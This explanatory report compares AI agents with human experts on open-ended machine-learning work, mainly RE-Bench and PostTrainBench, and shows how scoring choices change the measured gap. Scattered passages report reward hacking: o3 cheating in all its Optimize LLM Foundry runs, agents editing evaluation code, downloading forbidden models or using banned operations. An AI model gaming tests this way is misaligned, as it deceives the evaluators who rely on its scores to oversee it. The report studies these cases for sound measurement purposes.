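# AI agents and human experts on open-ended machine-learning work: how large the gap is and what changes it

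## What is compared, and how a gap is calculated

Machine-learning research improves AI models through choosing training data, writing training code, running experiments and judging the results. People used to do nearly all of this work, but AI companies now give parts of it to AI agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop so that they can use tools, execute code and see the results. OpenAI says that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the later training of a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder, a researcher told Sol to find the training settings, pick the processors, launch the script and check that it ran. It is hard to tell from outside how much of that was research and how much was running a pipeline that people had already built.

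AI agents do much better than human experts in some studies and much worse in others. Even within a single study, which group does better can change when both get more hours to work. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what the researchers compared and how they calculated the gap.

### Post-training and other open-ended work

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small base model continuing an instruction as if it were a passage of text, so a request for dinner ideas might produce several more requests in the same style. Further training, called post-training, turns a base model into a usable assistant. If the organisation behind a base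 model also releases a post-trained version, that version is the official instruct model.

Post-training relies mainly on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model until it is more likely to produce similar responses. The results depend heavily on the examples, and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these vary in quality and often fail to convey finer human preferences. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. To base the scores on human preferences, annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learns from thousands of such rankings to predict which answers people prefer. Its predictions then serve as the scores. For mathematics or code,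 a program can check the answers instead.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two methods as complementary and points out that reinforcement learning often needs a lot of exploration when it starts without demonstrations. One reason to do some fine-tuning first is that reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never produces a right answer.

This work runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, which are chips that carry out many calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 is a GPU for data centres. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one GPU, so ten hours on one H100 and one hour on ten H100s are both ten GPU-hours. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can post-train small models. It gives each agent ten hours on one H100, which rents for $2.50 to $3 an hour according to the paper. Official post-training takes thousands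 of GPU-hours, at least a hundred times as much.

An open-ended task has no single correct answer. Better solutions score higher, and whoever attempts the task chooses the method. Post-training, speeding up training code and finding a new training method are all open-ended. In PostTrainBench, for example, agents received a base model, a target test and a machine, but no starter code, training data or suggested settings. Repairing a program until it passes a fixed set of tests is not open-ended, because the work ends once the tests pass. The result of an open-ended task can only be judged as better or worse than some reference, so the choice of reference matters a lot.

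### The agent and how researchers run it

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the software that provides the model's tools, prompts, memory handling and control loop. The scaffold shows the model a record of the work so far, and the model replies with text that includes a request, such as a command to run. The scaffold executes the request, adds the output to the record and shows the model the updated record. This repeats until the model stops or its time runs out. Rank and colleagues print one such run, which took 104 turns over nine hours and twenty minutes. Their agents had tools for reading and writing files, running commands, searching files and the web, and keeping track of a long session.

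*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that an agent cannot work without a scaffold that includes a loop, a tool, some memory and a way to return a result. Under this hypothesis, a few additions, such as the ability to run commands, then raise success quickly, and further effort goes mostly into safety and convenience. There is contrary evidence from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents across nine benchmarks, which found drastic differences in cost and accuracy between scaffolds and no simple rule for which scaffold suits which model.

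The scaffold is one part of elicitation, the term for every choice about how to run an agent that affects its score. Another part is the prompt, which states the goal and the rules and may tell the agent to use all the time it has. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons in text before it acts. More effort can help, but it uses up time and fills the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. When the window fills, the scaffold has to compress or drop older material, which may include an instruction from the first hour. The time limit caps how many experiments the agent can run, and the hardware limits how large each one can be. Internet access lets the agent fetch data and documentation, as well as the answers to the test if nobody blocks access to them.

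For its mobile tasks, *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer's screen, allowed 60 model responses and 45 minutes of agent time, capped the length of each response, and set reasoning effort to high. Changing any of these settings may change the score.

Allowing more attempts can raise a score without any change in the agent. Suppose an agent succeeds on one attempt in five. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^*k*, which is 20% for one attempt, 49% for three and 89% for ten. Keeping the highest-scoring attempt is called best-of-*k*. It is a reasonable way to use an agent when a score shows which attempt is best, but much less reasonable when a person would have to read all ten. A score alone does not show whether an agent made many attempts or refined one. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) warns that an agent that produces 40 mediocre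 program fixes and picks the best may outscore one that keeps improving a single good fix.

For these reasons, a measured score is usually a lower bound on what the model could do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats its own measurements this way. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it measured. Few benchmark teams can do that for every model they test. Treating a score as a lower bound assumes that it isn't inflated, and an agent that has trained on the test questions may be weaker than its score suggests.

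### Five stand-ins for the human

The human reference, meaning the human performance against which agents are compared, varies even more. The most direct kind comes from people attempting the same task under the same limits. Suppose twelve engineers each receive a small base model, one H100 and ten hours to post-train the model to answer school physics questions. The average score of their models on 100 unseen questions is the reference. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gathered 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts on research-engineering tasks, a total of 568 hours of skilled work. Such comparisons are expensive. They are also a little unrealistic, because the limits that make them fair require people to finish an unfamiliar problem within hours, which researchers seldom have to do.

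Researchers can compare the agent's work with a product that a human team has already finished, without paying to make one. Suppose the company behind that same base model has released its own post-trained version, which answers 80 of the 100 questions. The company's team had far more computing power and time than the agent, but it was building a general assistant, whereas the agent could devote all its resources to physics. Rank and colleagues, who use official instruct models as their reference, make both points about their own results.

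In some fields, a record of past human progress can serve as the reference. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time. If entrants in such a contest cut the time from 60 minutes to 30 over two years and published every step, an agent would start from the 60-minute version and its result would be compared with the 30-minute one. Such a record combines the successes of many people and leaves out their dead ends. The agent's model may also have been trained on descriptions of those successes.

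Researchers can estimate how long a task would take a human without having anyone attempt it. For example, two engineers might look at a broken data pipeline and judge that a skilled person would need six hours to repair it. If the agent repairs the pipeline, the researchers credit it with a six-hour task. This method takes little enough effort to use on hundreds of tasks, but it includes no check on whether the engineers' estimates are right.

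Finally, an expert can judge the result. For example, a researcher who has spent a year studying whether a training trick still works in larger models might read an agent's paper on the same question and say she would reject it because the experiments do not support the conclusion. She can catch faults that no automatic score measures. But another expert might be more lenient, and her own opinion may change if she knows that a machine wrote the paper.

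### The share of the gap closed

Where the human reference is a score on the same scale as the agent's, a single formula puts different tasks on a common footing:

share of the gap closed = (agent score − starting score) ÷ (human reference score − starting score)

The starting score is the score before the agent does any work. An agent that makes no progress gets 0%, one that matches the human reference gets 100%, and one that ends with a worse score than it started with gets a negative percentage. The formula doesn't work for time estimates or verdicts, because neither provides a human score.

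In the physics example, the base model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, the agent's post-trained version answers 44, and the company's official version answers 80. The agent's version gained 24 points over the base model, which is 40% of the 60 points the official version gained.

Suppose someone objects that the base model's score of 20 understates its physics ability because it wrote its answers in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting, as opposed to zero-shot, which gives none), it answers 32 questions correctly. Someone else objects that ten hours of an agent's work should be compared with ten hours of an engineer's, and the twelve engineers averaged 50. Both objections are fair, but they change only the scores used for comparison, and the agent's model still answers 44 questions correctly.

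| Starting score | Agent | Human reference | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, zero-shot | 44 | 80, official version | 24 ÷ 60 = 40% |
| 32, few-shot | 44 | 80, official version | 12 ÷ 48 = 25% |
| 20, zero-shot | 44 | 50, engineers with ten hours | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% |
| 32, few-shot | 44 | 50, engineers with ten hours | 12 ÷ 18 = 67% |

The same piece of work can close a quarter of the gap or four-fifths of it, depending on how the gap is calculated. If the engineers had been beginners and averaged 40, it would have closed 120% of the gap.

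*ResearchGym* (2026), which gives agents research problems from published papers, instead divides the agent's score by the best published score. In the physics example, that gives 44 ÷ 80, or 55%. This is higher than the 40% from the first formula, but an agent that did nothing would already score 25% on this measure.

An agent's share of the human improvement also depends on which of several valid units is used. In the training contest, people cut the time from 60 minutes to 30. An agent that cuts it to 45 achieves 50% of the human improvement in minutes saved. In speed, it achieves 33%, because it makes training 1.33 times as fast and people made it twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each halving of the time as an equal step, it achieves 42%.

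The formula also becomes unstable when the starting score is close to the reference score. If the base model had started at 78 against a reference of 80, one more or one fewer correct answer would change the result by 50 percentage points.

A study with several tasks has to combine their results. Suppose the agent also works on a chemistry test and goes from 10 to 19, where the official version scores 20. It has closed 90% of a 10-point gap. Averaging the two shares gives 65%, while adding up the points first (33 gained out of 70) gives 47%. Rank and colleagues weight each test by one divided by the distance between the base model and the official one. This makes the overall share equal to the plain average of the separate shares, so a test on which official post-training gained little counts as much as one on which it gained a lot.

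### Why people measure this

Forecasts of automated AI research use such comparisons. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues combined RE-Bench with other tasks for which they had human data. Their trend suggested that within five years AI systems would automate software tasks that take people a month.

The other reason is AI developers' safety thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research that can be met in either of two ways. The first is that Claude models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the doubling and further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. The policy distinguishes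 this from doubling researchers' productivity. Closing 80% of the gap on a benchmark would not show that either condition had been met, though it would be strange for either to be met while agents were still failing such benchmarks badly.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. He also quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic says it has now met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted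 most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Public benchmarks measure something much narrower, but an outside group can afford to run them. Renting GPUs for one agent's full run through PostTrainBench, which has 28 pairings of model and test, costs at most about $840.

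## RE-Bench: experts and agents given the same hours

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) is a set of seven machine-learning tasks that METR built to compare AI agents with human experts. METR released it in 2024, and Wijk and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. Research engineering is the practical side of machine-learning research: writing training code, making it faster, and running experiments to find out which settings work. Experts and agents attempted the same tasks on nearly identical machines, and the researchers compared their results at equal numbers of hours.

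The agents ran on 2024 models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, which much stronger models have since replaced. METR and Google DeepMind have both used the same tasks to test models released in 2026.

### The tasks and the scores

In the Optimize LLM Foundry task, the participant receives a script that fine-tunes a language model in 300 seconds and has to make it faster. The human reference solution takes 94 seconds, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

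Another task is to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs directly on a GPU. Code printed in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that the kernel computes prefix sums, or running totals along a list of numbers. For the list 3, 1, 4, the prefix sums are 3, 4, 8. The scorer compares the kernel's output with a known correct answer and measures how long the kernel takes.

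In Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest, the participant writes software around a language model to help it solve as many programming-contest problems as possible in Rust. The remaining tasks include fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer questions, and building a language model from a restricted set of operations.

The tasks are scored in different units, such as seconds and contest problems solved, so their raw scores can't be averaged. The benchmark therefore converts each result to the share of the gap closed between the starting solution, which scores 0, and a strong human-written reference solution, which scores 1.

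### The experts

METR recruited its 61 experts from its staff's professional contacts, applicants for its research jobs and graduate students it contacted, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). All had professional experience in machine learning, and METR matched them to tasks in their own areas. They could use language models, so the human scores are those of experts who had access to the AI assistants of 2024.

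METR asked the experts to reach a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight, and recorded their scores at both points. It acknowledges that having two goals may have lowered both scores, because the experts had to balance quick gains against slower strategies.

About 58 of the 71 attempts (82%) scored above zero. In the other 13 or so, an expert worked for a full day without improving on the starting solution. About 17 attempts (24%) matched or beat the reference solution. METR reports an average score of 0.64 after eight hours, so the typical expert fell well short of the reference solution. Each task had only about ten attempts, so one unusually strong or weak expert can noticeably change its average.

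### The crossover

Which group came out ahead depended on the number of hours:

| Total hours per task | Result | Where the human score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Best agents score four times as high as experts | Scores two hours into an eight-hour attempt |
| 8 | Experts narrowly ahead | Scores at the end of the attempt |
| 32 | Experts score twice as high as the best agents | Best of four different experts' attempts |

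Agents lead at two hours partly because people start slowly. An expert has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the scorer rewards and wait for the first experiments to finish, whereas a model can read the same code in seconds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a small set of issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The RE-Bench experts were likewise new to the code they were given. They were also pacing themselves for eight hours, and might have achieved more in the first two if they had planned to stop then.

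For the 32-hour result, METR took the best of four eight-hour attempts by different experts, so nobody worked for 32 hours. If every attempt had a 24% chance of matching the reference solution, at least one of four would match it 67% of the time (1 − 0.76^4). In practice the chance varies by task, but the calculation shows how much this procedure helps the human score. Some experts scored zero and others beat the reference, so keeping the best attempt raises the score a great deal without anyone working longer. A single expert with four working days might do better than that, or get stuck.

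### How best-of-*k* works, and how to split the hours

The agents' scores also come from best-of-*k*. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers fix the length of a run, for example 30 minutes.
2. They start many runs of the agent on the same task. Each begins from a fresh copy and has no access to the others.
3. They draw *k* of these runs at random and keep the highest score. With 30-minute runs, a two-hour budget allows four runs and an eight-hour budget allows sixteen.
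4. They repeat the draw many times, so that the result does not depend on one lucky selection.

Time budgets that count as equal can use the hours very differently. METR tested DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, in 30-minute runs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a 32-hour budget as sixteen two-hour runs. The company made 24 such runs, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them and took the highest score in each sample. Four experts working eight hours each also use 32 hours in total.

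An invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a good solution in half an hour, 20% in two hours and 30% in eight. It finds most of what it will ever find early on, and then it mostly repeats itself. A person has no chance in half an hour, because the reading alone takes longer than that, but has a 10% chance in two hours and 60% in eight. Each has eight hours to spend:

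| Eight hours spent as | Agent: chance of at least one good solution | People: chance of at least one good solution |
|---|---|---|
| 16 attempts of 30 minutes | 81% | 0% |
| 4 attempts of 2 hours | 59% | 34% |
| 1 attempt of 8 hours | 30% | 60% |

The agent does best when the researchers restart it often, while people do best working without interruption. The way the time is divided can therefore change which one comes out ahead, even though their abilities stay the same. The person would be far ahead if both had a single eight-hour attempt, but the agent would be ahead if each had its time divided in the way that suited it best.

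Restarting is worthwhile because agents can get stuck. METR saw DeepSeek-V3 repeat the same failing action a very large number of times within a run. A new run discards the record of the bad start, and since the runs are independent, sixteen can run at once on sixteen machines and finish in half an hour. People cannot restart in this way, so the researchers would need sixteen people to get sixteen fresh attempts.

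Extra runs eventually stop helping, though. In the example, the agent's chance of at least one good solution is 34% with four short runs, 81% with sixteen and 99.9% with sixty-four. More runs than that add almost nothing unless some of them produce a better solution. If that solution takes three hours of connected experiments to find, no number of half-hour runs will find it. This is one plausible reason the agents of 2024 led early and then gained less than people did from additional hours.

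Using a better model also helped more than adding hours. DeepSeek-V3 with 16 hours performed roughly as well as OpenAI's o1 with one hour. METR placed DeepSeek-V3 with eight hours at the 24th percentile of experts, so about three-quarters of the experts did better.

### The scaffold changes the result too

Wijk and colleagues tried several run lengths and more than one scaffold, including METR's basic Modular scaffold and AIDE. In *AIDE*, Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe the latter as a search through possible programs. Most of them work at Weco AI, which makes it.

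AIDE stores each program it has tried, along with its score, as a point on a tree instead of keeping one long record of the work. It first asks the model for several different drafts and runs them all. If a draft crashes, AIDE sends the model the error and asks for a repair, up to a fixed number of times. Otherwise it takes the best working program so far and asks for one change, such as a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). Changing one thing at a time makes it possible to tell from the new score whether the change helped. In each request, AIDE includes a short summary of earlier attempts and their scores, which keeps the context window from filling up. At the end, it returns the highest-scoring program on the tree.

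A single AIDE run is therefore already a kind of best-of-*k*. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE with o1-preview outperformed the experts at time budgets of up to six hours, after which the experts caught up.

METR used different scaffolds and run lengths for different models, depending on what worked for each. For DeepSeek-V3 it chose AIDE, which had scored better in early runs than Triframe, a scaffold that has the model propose six possible commands at each step, rate them and execute the highest-rated one. Choosing a setup for each model is a sensible way to find out what it can do, but a difference between two models' scores may partly reflect how well METR matched each to its scaffold.

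### Why agents did better on some tasks

In the agents' most striking success, AIDE with o1-preview wrote a kernel that ran faster than those of all nine experts whose attempts METR had for comparison, even when the experts were given more time. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the task's robust evaluation signal. A kernel's output is either right or wrong, and its running time is a single number. Both results are available almost as soon as the code runs, so an agent can try many small changes and keep the ones that help.

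The same habit of making small local patches hurt AIDE on the Rust task. AIDE is designed to work this way, since each improvement is one change to the current best program. If the current approach is wrong, the agent needs to abandon it, but the first step of a new approach will often score worse than the last step of the old one.

Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read transcripts of agents' runs on RE-Bench and other METR tasks. The agents still seemed to struggle when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information they needed. Of 32 failed runs by o1, 16 ended because the agent gave up too early.

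Best-of-*k* is a poor way to score one task, the scaling-law experiment. Participants run small training experiments and use them to predict good settings for a larger one, without ever seeing their score. METR noticed that models often did well by picking lucky numbers, which keeping the best of many runs would reward. In real research, nobody would know which of the sixteen guesses to keep. METR dropped the task from its DeepSeek-V3 evaluation, and Google DeepMind uses the average of the runs instead of the best one.

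High scores on the restricted-operations task are also hard to interpret, because models often used operations that the instructions forbid and the scorer did not always catch this. METR could not tell whether the models had ignored the rule or forgotten it.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

METR has published logs of its later runs, which record whether each run succeeded. For RE-Bench, success means reaching the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours, as Kwa and colleagues explain. A Stanford research group has compiled these results for the tasks of Wijk and colleagues. Some of the pass rates are:

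| Model | Released | Runs that reached the experts' eight-hour average |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 9% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% |

An individual expert would not pass every time either, since about 18% of expert attempts scored zero and others scored above zero but below the average. So Claude Opus 4.5, at 62%, may already have been close to a typical expert, and Claude Opus 4.6 was far more reliable than a typical expert. The narrow advantage that experts had on these tasks at eight hours in 2024 is gone.

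These are pass rates, so a run that barely reaches the human average counts the same as one that doubles it. Newer models also don't always score higher. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than GPT-5, an older model from the same company, but this may reflect a small number of runs or a poorly suited scaffold as much as any difference in ability. The experts' scores date from 2024, and the same people working with 2026's AI assistants would presumably set a higher average.

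Google DeepMind reports scores on RE-Bench's own scale, where 1 is the reference solution. It tested five of the seven tasks because the other two need internet access. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the longer-reasoning Deep Think mode, averaged 1.27. Best-of-*k* scoring, which keeps the best of several runs, can account for most of the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's average and its 35% pass rate in METR's logs. If a model passes 35% of single runs, at least one run in sixteen will pass 99.9% of the time, assuming that the runs are independent and the tasks equally hard. The scaffold and the selection of tasks may also contribute to the difference.

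Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.27 is about level with the best of four experts at 32 hours, according to a rough estimate from the original results. At eight hours, the experts averaged about 0.64 and the best agents perhaps 0.6. The agents' score should not fall with more runs, so it was at least 0.6 at 32 hours. The experts scored twice as much as the agents at 32 hours, or at least 1.2. This estimate covers seven tasks and Google DeepMind's average covers five, so a small lead in either direction means little. Still, experts no longer have anything like the twofold advantage they had over the agents of 2024.

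Much of the progress has come from a few tasks. In November 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro performed about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on most of the five tasks, but scored roughly twice as high on the scaling-law experiment and on Optimize LLM Foundry. The scaling-law gain is more informative because that score is an average over runs, so one lucky guess cannot explain it.

On Optimize LLM Foundry, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the 94 seconds of the human reference solution. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human score. Measured in seconds saved, the model's improvement was 123% of the human one (253 ÷ 206), and on a logarithmic scale it was 160%.

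METR also caught o3 cheating on this task in all 21 of its runs. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports 39 cheating runs out of 128 across RE-Bench. METR excludes the successful cheats it detects from its reported scores. Google DeepMind's card does not describe how Gemini 3.1 Pro saved the time.

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench as an early warning for one of its safety thresholds. A model would reach that threshold if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a comparable cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 but stayed below the alert level the company sets ahead of the threshold. The company regards the tasks as a narrow part of what AI researchers do. It reasons that a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up AI progress much, which leaves open how much a model with a high score would.

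## PostTrainBench: agents against officially post-trained models

PostTrainBench compares models trained by agents to the official instruct versions of the same base models. These official versions are much harder to match than the human experts' scores in RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the experts' eight-hour average in 97% of its RE-Bench runs. It was also the best agent on PostTrainBench in March 2026, but it closed only 36% of the gap between the base models and the official ones. That figure drops to 15% if the gap is measured from a different, equally defensible starting score.

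### The models, the tests and the rules

Rank and colleagues use four small base models: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, and Gemma-3-4B from Google. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

An agent works on one base model and one test at a time. There are seven tests:

| Test | What the trained model has to do | How its answers earn credit |
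|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | Exact match |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems | Exact match |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | Exact match |
| HumanEval | Complete Python functions from a description | The code works on the first try |
| BFCL | Turn a request into a function call, the text that makes a program carry out an action | Exact match |
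| ArenaHard-Writing | Write creatively | GPT-5-mini compares the text with one by the official Qwen3-1.7B |
| HealthBench-Easy | Continue a medical conversation | GPT-5-mini grades the reply against a list of criteria |

Four models and seven tests make 28 pairings, and each run gives an agent ten hours on one H100 to work on one pairing. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on every pairing, or 84 runs per agent. The agent can check the time left, use the internet freely and run the evaluation script as often as it likes. It has to write the training code and find the data itself, and it has nobody to ask for help.

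The agent may train only the base model it received. It may not train on the test's questions or answers, or change the evaluation script. It may look at the test questions, and it may download and run other models as long as it doesn't submit them as its own work.

Some of these rules came from early trials, in which Rank and colleagues found that one agent had edited the evaluation code to raise its score and another had downloaded an official instruct model instead of training the base model. The team rewrote the instructions and added a judge, a second agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex. The judge reads the code from each run and checks whether the training data included test material and whether the agent used a forbidden model.

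If the judge finds a violation, the run receives the score of the untrained base model. A run that produces no working model gets the same score, according to PostTrainBench's website.

### How the agents spent their ten hours

In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions for HumanEval. The untrained model solved none of 20 trial problems. The agent looked up a public dataset of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test problems, and began training on about 203,000 examples. The job was 38% complete when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours.

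With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. The new model failed to load because a configuration file was missing. After the agent fixed that, the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems, and another round of training on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The agent's own model calls cost $4.62.

Most of this was ordinary engineering, and the agent spent little effort choosing a method. The same was true of the other agents. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and improved their results by changing the data and training settings. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script for each task, sometimes more.

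Only agents running on Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after some supervised fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used reinforcement learning on 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. In these runs, a program checked whether each answer was correct. Only one run used a method that learns from preferences between answers. Rank and colleagues expect that agents will need reinforcement learning, training data from stronger models or entirely new methods to approach the official scores.

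### The March 2026 result

Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 overall, against 7.5 for the base models and 51.1 for the official instruct models. Each score below is an average over the four models:

| Test | Base models | Opus 4.6 | Official instruct models | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
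| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench-Easy) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-Writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |
| Overall, with the paper's weights | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |

The overall share is (23.2 − 7.5) ÷ (51.1 − 7.5) = 15.7 ÷ 43.6, or 36%. This equals the plain average of the seven shares because the paper gives less weight to tests with larger gaps.

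Closing the gap completely on any one test adds about 6.2 points (one-seventh of 43.6) to the overall score. Opus 4.6 gained about 5.5 of those 6.2 points on function calling, more than a third of its total improvement.

The weights also let a few answers on a hard test change the overall score considerably. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so the four models answer 120 between them. The base models' score corresponds to two correct answers, Opus 4.6's to six and the official models' to 35. Opus 4.6's four extra correct answers over the base models raised its overall score as much as an eight-point gain in creative writing would have.

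Other agents outscored Opus 4.6 on some tests. GPT-5.2 scored 55.9 on grade-school mathematics, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.4 on Python functions. Picking the best agent for each test after seeing the results would still close only about 45% of the gap. Several weaker agents scored about the same as the base models or slightly lower.

### How the starting score changes the result

Part of the improvement was in the format of the models' answers. Rank and colleagues therefore also tested the base models with a few worked examples in the prompt and without the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the reply. This raised the overall score from 7.5 to 18.1 without any training.

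From that start, Opus 4.6 gained 5.1 points out of a possible 33.0, or 15%. The shares for the separate tests change even more:

| Test | Base models, few-shot | Opus 4.6 | Official instruct models | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Science questions | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 21% |
| Creative writing | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 1% |
| Competition mathematics | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 0% |
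| Medical conversations | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | −1% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | −10% |
| Python functions | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | −17% |

The models Opus 4.6 trained scored lower on four of the seven tests than the untrained models did with examples in the prompt. The difference was tiny on competition mathematics but almost seven points on Python functions. The agent's gain on function calling added about 5.5 points to its overall score, more than its whole lead of 5.1, so it was slightly behind on the other six tests combined.

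The plain average of these shares is 12%, slightly below the overall 15%, because the overall figure still uses weights from the zero-shot gaps. Only five of the 22 agent setups that Rank and colleagues list scored above 18.1.

The few-shot score is also an imperfect starting point, because the few-shot models were tested under somewhat easier conditions than the trained ones. The base models' score on the standard grade-school mathematics test rose from 20.4 to 45.0 in the few-shot comparison, even though that test already includes ten worked examples. Examples alone can't explain the rise, and much of it probably comes from removing the chat template.

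The better starting score depends on the question. The zero-shot score of 7.5 is suitable for judging whether an agent can turn a base model into one that answers in the required form, which is useful work that the official teams also had to do. The few-shot score is better for judging whether the agent improved what the model can do, because measuring from it removes much of the credit for fixing the format. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30 relatively easily, since they can do so mostly by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

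On GPQA, a low starting score makes the share of the gap closed misleading. The questions are multiple choice, so random guessing would get 25% of them right. The base models scored 8.5% because many of their answers were in a form the scorer couldn't accept. After training, they scored 25.5%, about the same as guessing, but by the formula the agent closed 61% of the gap.

If the starting score were 25%, the agent would have gained half a point compared with the official models' 11.2, or 4% of their gain. That one change would lower its overall share from 36% to 28%. The official models score 36.2% on this test, which is not far above chance. Models this small may not know much graduate-level science.

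### Where agents beat the official models

Rank and colleagues highlight three cases in which an agent's model outscored the official one:

| Base model | Test | Agent's model | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Function calling | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Function calling | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Science questions | 33% | 31% |

The first result came from GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The SmolLM3-3B result is impressive in a different way because Hugging Face had specifically trained its official model to use tools. The two-point lead on science questions is small enough that it could be due to chance.

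Function calling suits post-training by agents because the model has to learn a strict format and fill in the right values, and a program can check every answer immediately. Few-shot prompting raised the average only from 1.5 to 1.7, which left a lot of room for training to improve it. Agents also led on the RE-Bench kernel task, where feedback was similarly quick and exact.

These are individual successes, however. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8% on function calling across twelve runs, three on each of the four base models. That is about the average it would get if four runs scored 89% and the other eight stayed at the base score. A single run could easily have produced no improvement.

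### Unequal resources and unequal aims

The official teams had far more computing and time than the agents, which each had ten hours on one GPU. An agent's failure to match those teams therefore does not show that it is worse at post-training than a human engineer would be under the same limits. PostTrainBench has no human score for that comparison because no engineers attempted the task under those limits.

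The agents had the advantage of specialising, because they trained a separate model for each of the seven tests. For Gemma-3-4B, for example, seven specialist models are compared with one official model. Each official model took all seven tests and also had to handle ordinary conversation, several languages and safety requirements that none of the tests covers.

A model trained for one task can become much worse at everything else without losing any points. The Gemma model that scores 89% on function calling, for example, might no longer be able to hold a conversation. Google would be unlikely to release such a model, even if it beat the official one on this test.

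These two inequalities don't offset each other evenly across tests. Extra computing probably matters most where training requires long reinforcement learning runs, and specialisation matters most where a test has a narrow format. The agents benefited fully from specialising in function calling. They could specialise in competition mathematics too, but still trailed the official models there by a wide margin.

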